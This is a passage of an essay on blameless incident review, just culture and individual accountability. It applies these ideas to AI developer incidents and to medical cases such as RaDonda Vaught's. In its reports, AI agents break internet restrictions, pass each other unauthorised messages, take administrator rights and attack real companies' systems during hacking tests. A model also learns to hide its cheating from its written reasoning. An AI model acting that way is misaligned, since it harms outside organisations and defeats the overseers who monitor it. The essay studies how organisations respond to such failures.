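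The fix was more automation. Cherny said his team had already made some improvements and was working on others, and that Claude would check the results. He rejected adding more process and said the answer was to find ways to go faster. Automating a step that people can forget is sensible, but somebody has to be responsible for noticing when the automatic check fails.

Forgiveness was also fairly easy to justify here because most of the damage fell on Anthropic, whose competitors could now study its code. A company is free to forgive an injury to itself, but it has less standing to forgive its own mistake when someone else is harmed.

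### Incidents that reached outsiders

Anthropic's evaluation incidents harmed other organisations. In its July account, Anthropic spreads responsibility between itself and its contractor, Irregular, but some details can be attributed to one or the other. Irregular chose the name of a fictional target, which turned out to match a real company's. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which set no limits on where Claude could search.

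Despite the even-handed wording, people still saw a culprit. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reported that Anthropic was "blaming misconfigured third-party testing environments". This is harsher than the company's own account, but it is understandable because Anthropic named the contractor and none of its own teams, which made the contractor the most specific party to blame.

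The July account also leaves out whose job it was to confirm that the machines were offline. Perhaps each company thought the other had checked, or perhaps nobody had been assigned the task, and these failures have different remedies. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards, which should at least make the duties clearer next time.

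Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day and published a week later, about the pace that Google recommends. In its later assessment, Anthropic concedes that rushing to disclose the incidents limited its first analysis. The company now thinks that what Claude wrote did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. After finding the fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

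The same assessment attributes some of the fault to the model. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also writes that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and that the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. On this account, people share the fault because they gave the model the opportunity to attack.

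METR may be able to say more about the people at Anthropic, because its agreement with the company lets it speak to employees, who can share confidential information. In its inquiry at OpenAI, METR did not ask about any employee's decision.

### Training on a model's reasoning

Google's October 2026 disclosure concerns training. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. To estimate the size of this effect, Google analysed a small existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's reasoning.

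Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its cheating at about the same rate. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the increase in unmentioned cheating, although the comparison covers only two runs.

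The passage Cheng quotes does not explain how the reasoning came under pressure or name any employee, team or contractor as the run's designer. The stakes were low, since the run was not part of any production model. But leaving out blame does not make the passage a blameless review, in which reviewers would also ask whether the people who set up the run knew that the training could affect the reasoning.

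Anthropic has more than once accidentally let training act on its models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* mainly discusses an error that exposed this reasoning to the scoring system in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two other models, and a separate, much smaller one had already affected Claude Opus 4.6. The post speculates that this happened because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for making sure that all of them avoided the mistake. It estimates that a reasonably reliable check would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

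### Who owns the process?

If that guess is right, it supports the main objection to blameless review, which is that blaming "the process" can shield careless managers. People decide whether to spend two weeks on a check and whether a release step stays manual. Nolan notes that an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. The employee who made the mistake in March 2026 may have been unlucky, but whoever ran the release process had about a year to learn from the first leak. Lean Blog, which opposes firing people for such mistakes, accepts that questions about why a step was manual often lead back to the people in charge.

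Blameless language can make this harder to see. In a hypothetical example in Google's workbook, a vice-president asks after an outage why nobody listened to the person who must have known that the plan was bad. The workbook treats this as a lapse into blame and suggests asking instead whether there were any warning signs "we could have heeded". The new question is kinder, but it leaves out who received the warning. OpenAI's statement that early "signals" should have triggered a response also leaves out who received them, which makes the advice of 27 June hard to learn from.

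The reply is that a review that stops at "the process" is unfinished, because it must also name who owns each process. Google's rules partly meet this requirement by assigning owners to repairs. The workbook criticises a sample review for listing four owners instead of one and for leaving its actions without owners, on the grounds that clear ownership leads to accountability. To answer the objection, a review must also record who owned the failed step before the incident, what they knew about its weaknesses, and whether they had the time and authority to fix them. For the Claude Code leak, this would mean naming whoever was responsible for the release process after February 2025. Anthropic may have done so internally, but it has not done so in its public statements about the leak.

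An owner named in a review may not be at fault, since they may have asked for staff to automate the step and been refused, but being named will still feel like an accusation. A manager who expects punishment has the same reason to keep quiet as an engineer who does, so a consistent blameless review has to protect both. Many people will find it harder to accept protecting the manager, who had more power to prevent the failure.

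It is also unclear what should happen when a named owner repeatedly leaves the same repair undone. When incidents repeat, Google's workbook advises asking whether repairs are taking too long or being passed over for new features, and it recommends rewarding staff who finish them. Supporters of individual accountability think repeated neglect should eventually be penalised.

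## The case for sorting conduct with a culpability test

Supporters of just culture accept most of the argument for blameless review, but not the promise to rule out punishment. They want an organisation to discipline recklessness and malice, and to explain beforehand how it will use a culpability test to distinguish them from honest mistakes. If a manager repeatedly left a repair undone, they would first work out what kind of conduct it was.

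### Between punishing everyone and excusing everyone

The best-known version of this position is in Reason's *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997). Reason thought it unacceptable to punish every error. He cited, as an example of that approach, a 1978 English judgment in which Lord Denning held that a single failure to meet the standard could justify dismissal in some highly skilled jobs. Everyone makes mistakes, so an employer who applied this rule consistently would eventually have to dismiss every pilot and control-room operator. Punishment also tends to come long after the act, and Reason interpreted the psychology as showing that delayed punishment mostly causes resentment without improving behaviour.

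He thought excusing everything was equally unacceptable. Front-line staff usually know which colleagues habitually bend the rules, and they lose respect for a disciplinary system that never punishes them. They are also the people a reckless colleague is most likely to hurt. This last point is weaker at an AI developer, where an escaped agent threatens outsiders more than colleagues.

David Marx, an aircraft engineer who later took a law degree, adapted the idea for hospitals. In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), he writes that he knows of no organisation, even among those that call themselves blame-free, that would not discipline someone for recklessness. If he is right, companies that hold blameless reviews also have a limit on what they will excuse, and their staff don't know where it is. An engineer deciding whether to admit a mistake might well prefer a written limit, but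 it would also remind her that she could be punished, just when the company most needs her to talk.

### Reason's decision tree

Several people may have contributed to an accident, so an investigator using Reason's tree examines each unsafe act separately. The questions come in this order:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it was sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the police.
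2. Was the person under the influence of an unauthorised substance? If so, they are highly culpable, though less so if they took it for a medical condition.
3. Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures? If so, the investigator asks whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were, this was a "possible reckless violation". If they were not, the system induced the violation.
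4. If the person was not knowingly breaking a rule, might a comparable colleague have made the same error? If not, the investigator looks for gaps in the person's training, selection or experience. With such gaps, the system induced the error. Without them, it was a "possible negligent error".
5. If a colleague might have done the same, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests that the person needs training or counselling.

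Reason illustrates the second question with a 1975 flight to Nairobi. The co-pilot of a Boeing 747 misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the height of the airfield. The captain pulled up with just over 200 feet to spare. The co-pilot had picked up a tapeworm on holiday and was treating himself with unauthorised drugs that made him drowsy. Reason thought this was reprehensible but less blameworthy than taking drugs for fun.

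The Clapham Junction rail disaster shows how someone can fail the substitution test and still escape blame. A technician had wired a signal box badly, making mistakes that a properly trained colleague would have avoided. But he was largely self-taught, and nobody had supervised him adequately, so Reason traced the mistakes to the system.

Reason was sure that sabotage and recreational drug use at work deserved severe punishment, and that most other unsafe acts were blameless. He left a grey area between these, including possible recklessness and possible negligence, where he could only recommend careful judgement. His decision tree is therefore most decisive in the cases that people could most easily judge without it.

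### How strict is the substitution test?

Reason took the substitution test from Neil Johnston, who wrote about aviation safety. Investigators must imagine someone with similar qualifications and experience to the person involved, who sees events as they appeared at the time. This is meant to stop them from comparing a real person with an ideal one.

But Reason words the test in three ways that differ in strictness. A person passes the first version if a replacement would probably have behaved the same way, the second if their peers say they could not be sure of avoiding the same error, and the third, used in the decision tree, if some equally competent colleague could have made it. Suppose three out of ten comparable engineers would have left a route to the internet open. An engineer who left it open fails the first version, because a replacement would probably have closed it. She passes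 the other two, because few of her peers could be sure of avoiding the error and some colleagues clearly could have made it.

British Airways adopted something close to the most lenient version of the substitution test. Its order to flight crews in the 1990s, which Reason quotes, reserved discipline for rare cases in which an employee did something that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training would have done. A developer that adopts the test should choose its wording before it has a case to decide.

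The test also measures whether conduct was normal, which is different from whether it was safe. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) mentions staff who turned down an alarm's volume. Investigators first thought this was reckless, then learned that many others on the unit did it too. That is a good reason not to single anyone out, but it also means the whole unit was missing alarms.

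### Marx and the risk a person chose to take

Marx's 2001 primer describes four overlapping categories of conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. People often credit it with only three. Marx uses three invented cases from blood transfusion to show how the categories differ.

In one case, a technologist goes to fetch blood that a patient had stored for their own use. A colleague interrupts with a question, and she comes back with donor blood instead. A computer check catches the mistake. In another, a worker who draws blood knows that she must label the tubes at the bedside. The bright lights annoy the patient, so she quickly turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station. There she labels someone else's tube by mistake, and the patient later has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. In the last case, a technologist who dislikes her supervisor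 skips the second check on a unit of blood and forges an absent colleague's initials. The blood turns out to be correct.

Marx considers the forger the most culpable by far, although she harmed nobody. She knew what the second check was for. The worker with the tubes also knowingly broke a rule, but she was trying to comfort a patient and saw no serious risk in it.

An employer who judged by results, which is outcome bias, would punish the worker with the tubes instead. Marx describes a Texas hospital whose written policy had until recently scored nurses' medication errors this way. A harmless error added 5 points and a death added 70, and a nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed for gross negligence. A drunk nurse who was lucky might score between 10 and 20.

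Marx also thought it was a mistake to judge people by whether they broke a rule, although this approach is more appealing. Rules overlap and sometimes don't fit the case, so a good nurse may have to break one to save a patient. Violations can also become routine. One American airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy. Most of these violations were habits that staff did not realise were dangerous. Marx therefore preferred to judge people by the risks they knowingly took.

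Negligence remained awkward for this approach, because a negligent person should have noticed a risk but did not. Marx's table classes the forgetful technologist as negligent as well as mistaken, so an employer who disciplined negligence would also discipline ordinary forgetfulness. In the PSNet interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he used three categories instead. Human error is inadvertent. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut the person has come to think is acceptable, such as skipping an identity check on a familiar patient. Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way. The usual summary is that managers should console people for errors, coach them out of at-risk behaviour and discipline them for recklessness. In 2019 Marx expanded the list to five by adding two categories, causing harm knowingly and causing it on purpose.

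The middle category, at-risk behaviour, is the most useful for an AI developer because it describes competent people who get used to a risk. However, the line between at-risk and reckless behaviour can shift. Marx told PSNet that a surgeon who refused to scrub before an operation would strike everyone as reckless, while doctors on their rounds cleaned their hands only about half the time and nobody objected. Hospitals could declare it reckless to skip the "time out", a pause for safety checks before surgery, but he expected skipping it to become merely at-risk again if they took no action against surgeons who did so. On this view, what counts as reckless depends partly on what managers have tolerated.

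### The NHS tests

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) turned Reason's tree into official guidance. In the early 2000s its National Patient Safety Agency produced the Incident Decision Tree, which led managers through tests of deliberate harm, health, foresight and substitution. NHS England's *A just culture guide* (2018) replaced it. A manager using the guide asks up to five questions about a single action or failure to act, and stops at the first that gives a result.

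| Question | Answer that ends the test | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm: did the person intend to cause harm? | Yes | Management action, possibly including suspension and referral to regulators or the police |
| Health: are there signs of substance abuse, or of physical or mental illness? | Yes to any | Follow the substance abuse policy or the policy on health at work |
| Foresight: did a protocol or accepted practice apply, was it workable and in routine use, and did the person knowingly depart from it? | No to any | Action against the individual is unlikely to be appropriate; look for wider causes |
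| Substitution: would comparable peers have done the same, did the person miss training that their peers received, or did senior staff fail to supervise? | Yes to any | Action against the individual is unlikely to be appropriate; look for wider causes |
| Mitigating circumstances: were there any significant ones? | Yes | Action against the individual may not be appropriate; take senior personnel advice |
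| | No | Training, supervision, a change of role or discipline |

The NHS guide and Reason's tree apply the substitution test to different people, which matters a great deal for the OpenAI case. Reason applied it to people who had not knowingly broken a rule. Under the NHS guide, only people who knowingly departed from a protocol or accepted practice reach this test, and the assessment of everyone else ends at the foresight question. Someone who carelessly broke a rule without knowing it could therefore be negligent in Reason's scheme, whereas the NHS would look for wider causes.

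NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) changes the order of the questions to substitution, foresight, deliberate harm, health and mitigating circumstances. The harm question now includes recklessness and wilful neglect, and the foresight question no longer requires a knowing departure. If peers would have done the same, or if no workable protocol applied, the manager returns to the ordinary inquiry unless there is still a concern that the person was reckless, wilfully neglectful or malicious. Managers can therefore identify some recklessness that they would miss using the 2018 guide. The new version could also be harsher on an honest but unusual mistake, because someone who did not know they were breaking a rule can now reach the last question, where discipline is an option.

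NHS England tries to limit this danger by restricting use of the culpability test. Managers may use it only after an inquiry into the wider system has raised a concern about an individual. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the personnel team must apply it together. NHS England advises that singling out an individual is rarely appropriate.

The 2018 guide was still on NHS England's website in June 2026, and the newer tool contains no statement that it replaces the older one, so both may be in use in hospitals. Vietnam Airlines also publishes a five-stage test that closely follows Reason's. *Promote a just culture*, from the UK's nursing regulator, the NMC, tells employers to consider whether a comparable colleague would have acted the same way before they report a nurse. NHS England has also extended just culture to data breaches and cyber security, the area of a health service's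 work that most resembles an AI developer's.

### Three decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has published too little about its staff for outsiders to judge them, but outsiders can use the questions in the 2018 guide to identify which missing facts would decide each case. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests deliberate harm, so that question is easy to set aside. Information about anyone's health is not public, nor should it be. The remaining questions concern foresight, substitution and mitigating circumstances.

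The guide is hard to apply to the team that saw agents using the message board in late May, because it assesses one person's action and OpenAI describes only what the group observed. Someone would first have to establish what each member saw and whom they told. A member who reported it is not at fault, and the guide should then be applied to whoever received the report.

If instead nobody reported it, the foresight question is whether a protocol or accepted practice required the team to. The agents were breaking a restriction on internet access, but a restriction on agents does not in itself require staff to report breaches. Breaches were also not necessarily obvious, because OpenAI allowed some runs limited access to the web and barred others. By August the company had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it was only then adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour. If no earlier rule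 or practice covered the sighting, the test ends there and nobody on the team deserves individual action.

If there were a standing instruction to report any forbidden internet access, and the team knew of it and normally followed it, failing to report the access would be a knowing departure from the instruction. The next question would be whether comparable colleagues would also have stayed silent. The whole team's silence would count in each member's favour, though they may simply have copied each other.

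Applying the culpability test to the on-call advice of 27 June requires the instructions the staff were working from, which are not available. Most security teams have some procedure for containing an intruder, but OpenAI has not published one, and a procedure written for human attackers may have exempted the company's own hacking tests. If no rule applied, or if responders routinely ignored the rule during such tests, action against individual staff is again unlikely to be appropriate.

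If a rule did require the responders to contain the activity and they knowingly ignored it, the substitution question becomes the important one. Other responders used to seeing hacking during hacking tests might well have given the same advice. If so, the test would end in these responders' favour. A senior colleague's failure to supervise them would have the same effect. If neither applied, tiredness or short staffing on a Saturday could still count as mitigation.

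Suppose, however, that the responders knew the agents had taken administrator rights the day before, but no rule told them how to respond. Under the 2018 guide, this knowledge makes no difference because they had no protocol to depart from. Under Marx's test, it would be central. They were reckless if they recognised a serious and unjustified risk and accepted it anyway. If they sincerely thought the risk was acceptable in a test of hacking, this was at-risk behaviour and called for coaching. The result from Reason's tree would depend on whether comparable colleagues might have done the same. A manager using the 2025 tool could go on to the question about recklessness, but only if the inquiry had raised a real concern about it. The choice of test could therefore decide the case before anyone examined the facts.

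If a team lead received the advice and kept the run going, the culpability test applies separately to that decision, and the lead may have known either more or less than the responders.

The restart on 7 July looks the most defensible of the three on the published facts. By then, OpenAI had removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the routes it had found and limited what agents could ask of the service. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI does not identify who or what made them. If the person approving the restart saw these failures, they could have taken them as evidence that the repair had worked, or as a sign that agents were still trying to get out.

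If the approver was one of the leaders who, by OpenAI's account, did not know about the message board, and had no reason to think that a required check was missing, the approver did not knowingly depart from a rule. That conclusion could change if somebody had told the approver about the board, or if OpenAI required an independent check before a restart and the approver skipped it to save time. In the first case, a restart that ignored the board might count as a knowing departure even without a written rule, because accepted practice in computer security is to understand how an intruder was operating before restoring the system. In either case, the test would continue to substitution, which would be hard to apply because very few people have ever had to make such a decision.

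### The people who know the answers

In all three cases, the judgment depends on what somebody knew. Logs and messages can establish some of this, but the rest has to come from the people who could be disciplined. Marx saw this difficulty in his own example. If the worker with the tubes had known that she could be disciplined for a deliberate violation, she might have claimed that she followed the procedure and had no idea how the mix-up happened. The hospital would then have learned nothing about labelling at the nurses' station.

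One solution is to keep the safety investigation, which is meant to produce lessons from the incident, separate from the process that judges the person. NHS England's advice on the 2018 guide excludes decisions about blame from safety investigations for this reason. The 2025 tool weakens this separation because managers now use the investigation's findings to answer several of the tool's questions, including whether peers would have done the same. A nurse who speaks candidly in the investigation may therefore provide evidence that is used to judge her own conduct.

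An AI developer would face the same choice. If it uses what people say in a review to answer the culpability questions, it should tell them so before they speak, and it can expect them to be more guarded. If it keeps the review separate from the culpability test, it must either interview people again or judge them on logs alone, and it may sometimes fail to discipline someone who deserved it. Keeping them separate seems to do less harm if recklessness is as rare as supporters of these tests believe.

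### Which rule did they break?

In each of the three OpenAI decisions, the 2018 guide probably clears the people involved because no written rule covered what the agents were doing. This is fair to them, but it could make the test almost useless in a field where the worst incidents are often the first of their kind. A developer could respond by relying on accepted practice from computer security, as with the restart, though someone would have to decide how far that practice applies to an AI agent. It could also judge people on the risk they recognised, as Marx would, which requires no rule but depends more heavily on people's own accounts.

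The best default is probably to clear everyone of blame the first time and then write a rule. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that staff must report would be such a rule. Under it, another team that saw agents passing each other unauthorised messages and told nobody could no longer say that no rule applied.

New rules also have to be practical enough for staff to follow every day. If most severe alerts turn out to be false, responders may start letting runs continue past OpenAI's new 30-minute limit while they investigate. After a few months the rule would no longer be in routine use, and under the 2018 guide nobody could be at fault for ignoring it. Managers would therefore need to check how often staff pause runs, and either enforce the rule or change it before an incident forces them to decide whether it still applies.

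### Who is a comparable colleague?

A hospital can compare a ward nurse with hundreds of people who have similar training. The responders of 27 June may have had only a few peers, and the result depends on which ones the developer chooses. A security specialist at a bank would probably see unauthorised movement through a network as an intrusion and isolate the machines. A researcher who runs hacking tests might see the same activity as a model doing what the test was designed to measure. OpenAI writes that recognising such behaviour can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. If so, perhaps no colleague had the knowledge to give better advice.

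Reason suggested a "jury" of peers, but at a single developer the jurors would probably be friends or rivals of the person being judged, and they might expect to need leniency themselves one day. Outsiders would be more independent, but many work for competitors, and the developer may not want to show them its systems.

A developer could instead turn the substitution test into a small experiment. The developer would take the alert as it appeared at the time, remove identifying details, mix it with ordinary alerts, and ask responders at several organisations whether they would stop the run. They should not know the outcome of the incident, which would reduce outcome bias. If most of them would let the run continue, it would be hard to blame the original responders. The experiment cannot recreate the conditions of a Saturday shift, and it would work best for incidents that are not yet public,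 since many people would recognise the widely publicised Hugging Face case. It would still be better than asking a manager to imagine what a colleague might have done.

### Do managers take the test?

These tests do not exempt managers, and Reason intended investigators to apply his decision tree to different people at various points in the sequence of events. But the questions suit someone who had a procedure to follow. The NHS guide ends the test for a junior employee who shows that senior staff failed to supervise, but it has no step that starts a test for the supervisor, so someone has to decide separately to do that.

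The foresight question also works in a manager's favour. Suppose OpenAI's responders had no clear instructions because an executive never got round to approving any. The responders broke no rule, so they pass the test. The executive probably broke no rule either, unless the company had set a deadline for the instructions. Managers who write fewer rules therefore make it harder for anyone to fail the test, including themselves.

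Status may bias the result further. Marx told PSNet that when his firm asked hospital staff about a doctor and a nurse who had each failed to clean their hands, it found radically different views of how to hold them accountable. An AI developer might similarly be quicker to test an on-call engineer than a vice-president.

To avoid this, a developer would have to give managers duties specific enough that investigators can tell whether they were met. It could name who must write the instructions for on-call staff and by when, and who approves a restart after an incident. Whenever the test cleared an employee because rules, training or supervision were missing, the investigators would have to apply it to the person responsible for providing them. They would also need enough independence to do so. In the NHS, the safety and personnel teams apply the test together, but at a company both may report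 to the executive whose decision is in question. The board or someone from outside would then have to take over.

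## The case for holding individuals answerable

A culpability test examines a single act after something has gone wrong. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two leading figures in American patient safety, were more worried about lapses that people repeat every day without consequences. They argued in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2009) that once a safe practice is proven, workable and widely known, people who keep ignoring it should face a penalty.

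Neither Wachter nor Pronovost opposed the system approach. Pronovost had developed checklists that reduced bloodstream infections in hospitals, and Wachter agreed that well-meaning people make most errors. They thought "no blame" had worked well but that hospitals were now applying it to problems it didn't suit.

### A week without pay for unwashed hands

Their main example was hand hygiene. At most hospitals, staff cleaned their hands only 30 to 70 per cent of the times they should, according to Wachter's post on The Health Care Blog, *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (2009). Neerukonda notes in *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (2011) that some hospitals had been running campaigns and installing gel dispensers for up to a decade. When Wachter asked hospitals how they planned to improve, they always told him they were fixing the system. He doubted that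 much of the system was left to fix when there was a dispenser every couple of feet. His own hospital would suspend him for not signing his discharge paperwork, but he could go five years without cleaning his hands and face no consequences.

Infection Control Today's *Preventing Medical Errors* describes the penalties they proposed. Staff who persistently failed to clean their hands would have to retrain, and would lose a week's pay and the right to treat patients for that week. Surgeons who repeatedly skipped the "time out" before an operation would lose two weeks in the operating room. Warnings and counselling would come first. In *Personal accountability in healthcare* (Wachter, 2012), he restated the conditions that a hospital should meet before it considers any penalty:

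1. The safety problem is important.
2. Strong evidence shows that the practice reduces harm.
3. The hospital has taught staff about the practice and the evidence.
4. The hospital has made the practice easy to follow and dealt with any unexpected side effects.
5. Staff understand which behaviour they will answer for.
6. The hospital has a fair and open way of auditing compliance.

These conditions exclude most mistakes. Wachter said in a Today's Hospitalist interview, *Is it time to put "no blame" in the corner?* (2009), that he did not want to penalise occasional slips by hard-working people. The penalties also depend on the habit rather than on whether a patient fell ill, which avoids outcome bias. There may be no alternative for infections, since they have many possible sources and, according to *Fostering hand disinfections in medical facilities*, an investigator probably could not reliably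 trace one to a particular member of staff.

Hardly anyone had tried this, which weakened the argument. Wachter knew of no hospital that used such penalties for safety practices. He guessed that a hospital would have to suspend one doctor "and then you'll be done". Low compliance showed that dispensers and posters were not enough, but not that suspensions would work. In a comment on Wachter's post, a doctor, Davis Liu, described a hospital where compliance rose from 7 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent after the chief executive began confronting people who skipped hand-washing. This is only an anecdote, and Liu mentions no suspensions, but if it is accurate, staff may just need to know that someone important is watching.

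### Deterrence, fairness and what injured people are owed

Deterrence makes most sense when people know what they are choosing. A surgeon who skips the time out to save two minutes can weigh the time saved against losing two weeks' pay, but a nurse who doesn't realise she has picked up the wrong drug has no such choice to make.

Wachter asked Chesley Sullenberger, an airline captain, what would happen to a pilot who refused to complete a pre-flight checklist. Sullenberger replied that the co-pilot would refuse to take off and the airline would fire the pilot. One reader of Wachter's post objected that a pilot who skips the checklist also risks dying in a crash. That risk makes aviation a poor guide to what penalties alone can achieve, but it may strengthen the case for penalties in fields where people's mistakes put them in less danger. Doctors don't catch most of the infections they spread,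 and an AI researcher is in little physical danger when an agent breaks into another company.

One argument for holding individuals answerable is that it is fair to careful colleagues, who put up with the inconvenience of a rule while others ignore it. Wachter quotes Reason's remark that "severe sanctions for the few can protect the innocence of the many". Even Leape, who had brought the system argument into mainstream medicine, told Wachter that doctors had no real incentive to follow rules because nothing happened when they didn't. Hospitals also can't rely on colleagues to speak up. In a 2010 survey that Wachter cites, a third of the doctors who could name an impaired or incompetent colleague admitted not reporting that person.

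Fairness also requires the same penalties at every rank. Wachter complained that some American hospitals disciplined nurses for recklessness while sparing doctors, who could take their patients and the revenue elsewhere. An AI developer could be tempted to spare a researcher whom its competitors would like to hire.

Injured patients have their own claim to see someone held answerable, since "no blame" is a bargain between an employer and its staff that patients never agreed to. Wachter and Pronovost denied that it was a moral imperative. They warned that if doctors would not discipline one another, regulators and legislators would conclude that the profession was protecting its own and would impose cruder penalties. *No Blame No Gain*, a philosophical paper, also argues that medicine should replace its no-blame culture with a "responsibility culture". Someone who has been wronged may want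 the person responsible to acknowledge it, even if punishment would prevent no further harm, though an honest explanation or an apology might provide that acknowledgement better than a fine.

Patients seem to be stricter than most staff. In *Responding to Clinicians Who Fail to Follow Patient Safety Practices* (2014), Driver, Katz, Wachter and colleagues surveyed 183 doctors, nurses, students and patients in San Francisco about three skipped safety practices. Patients favoured penalties after fewer lapses than nurses, students and junior doctors did, but there were only 20 patients and the scenarios were hypothetical. Every group was more willing to accept fines, suspension or dismissal than to have the hospital post a person's lapses on a public website. An employer that describes an employee's mistake in public may therefore be imposing a harsher penalty than it realises.

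### RaDonda Vaught's mistake

The case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, shows how far individual blame can go. On 26 December 2017 the hospital was preparing to discharge Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old with a brain injury. A doctor prescribed the sedative Versed to calm her before a scan, and Vaught went to get it from a computerised drug cabinet.

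Vaught could not find Versed under Murphey's name, according to the Tennessee Court of Appeals' *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* (2025). She therefore used the override, which lets nurses take drugs that are not on the patient's list, and typed at least the letters "VE". The cabinet brought up vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. She took it at 2:59 pm, ten minutes after a pharmacist approved the order for Versed, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

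She had several chances to notice that she had the wrong drug. Versed is a liquid and vecuronium comes as a powder. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* describes how she saw the powder and turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions, but never read the name on the front. The cap also carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. She injected it and left without monitoring Murphey because, by her account, another nurse had told her that this wasn't necessary. By the time staff discovered the error, Murphey was brain-dead.

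Vaught admitted her mistake after the mix-up was discovered. She told law enforcement officials that she had "probably just killed a patient" and later told the state nursing board that she had become complacent and distracted.

Vanderbilt was much less open. According to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale*, it fired Vaught but did not at first report the error to regulators, although it was required to, and it told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. It also reached a settlement that bars the family from discussing the death publicly. In a statement carried by Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018), the hospital said it had identified the error in a review at the time, so it is hard to attribute the missing report to ignorance.

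In October 2018 Tennessee's health department closed a complaint against Vaught without taking action. The next month, federal inspectors made an unannounced visit and learned of the death. The government threatened to end the hospital's contract with Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*). The inspectors found that the hospital had failed to ensure that all patients received care in a safe setting (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction*, 2018). Vanderbilt had classed paralysing drugs as high-risk, but had no specific precautions against taking one out by override. The government accepted the hospital's plan of correction on 29 November.

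In December the health department reopened Vaught's case after a new complaint based on the same facts, and the state began a criminal investigation. The nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. The court's account gives no reason for the health department's change of mind, though publicity is the obvious explanation.

### The prosecution and the nurses' reply

In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and acquitted her of reckless homicide. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) reports that prosecutors portrayed her as a nurse who had ignored her training and a series of warnings, then abandoned her patient. One prosecutor, Chad Jackson, compared her to a drunk driver, but "worse", because it was as if she had been driving with her eyes closed. He said Murphey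 was dead because Vaught "could not bother to pay attention to what she was doing".

Vaught's lawyer called her a scapegoat for problems with the hospital's drug cabinets and argued that she could not have recklessly disregarded the warnings if she sincerely believed she had the right drug. Other nurses testified that they could use overrides to get round delays while the hospital upgraded its technology, and a lead investigator for the prosecution said that Vanderbilt shared some responsibility. Terry Bosen, who ran medication safety at the hospital, testified that it had fixed the cabinets' technical problems weeks before the error. But after the verdict, Bosen wrote to the judge that Vaught had not acted with "intentional neglect", and that limits in the override software could lead a nurse to see the drug she expected to see.

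The American Nurses Association's *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, issued jointly with its Tennessee counterpart, described some mistakes as inevitable and objected to "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes". That description of the case was not quite accurate, because the charges concerned the injection and the lack of monitoring, although prosecutors did play the jury a recording of her admission. Begley (2022), a statement with the same title by the American Hospital Association's chief nursing officer, called criminal prosecution the wrong approach to unintentional acts. Both organisations also feared that the verdict would discourage reporting.

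Vaught faced up to eight years in prison. In May 2022 the judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would expunge the conviction, as KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reported. The judge mentioned her remorse, her clean record and the end of her nursing career. Murphey's son told the court that his mother would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, but that his father wanted the maximum sentence.

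Wachter and Pronovost's argument does not support the prosecution of Vaught. They wanted penalties for people who kept ignoring a practice after warnings. Reading a label is easy and every nurse knows to do it, but the published accounts do not show that anyone had warned Vaught. Using the override was more of a habit, but it was apparently common at the hospital. Marx would have reserved discipline for recklessness, and the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide.

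Wanting some personal consequence is still reasonable. Matthew Garvey, a nursing consultant who trained and worked with Vaught and now plans to defend other nurses in similar cases, told KFF Health News that he would have fired her and the nursing board should have acted immediately. Taking someone off a ward can protect patients even if it deters nobody. A prison sentence would have been harder to justify on safety grounds, because Vaught thought she was holding the right drug. The two largest makers of drug cabinets addressed the cause more directly by updating their machines, for example to make users type more than two letters.

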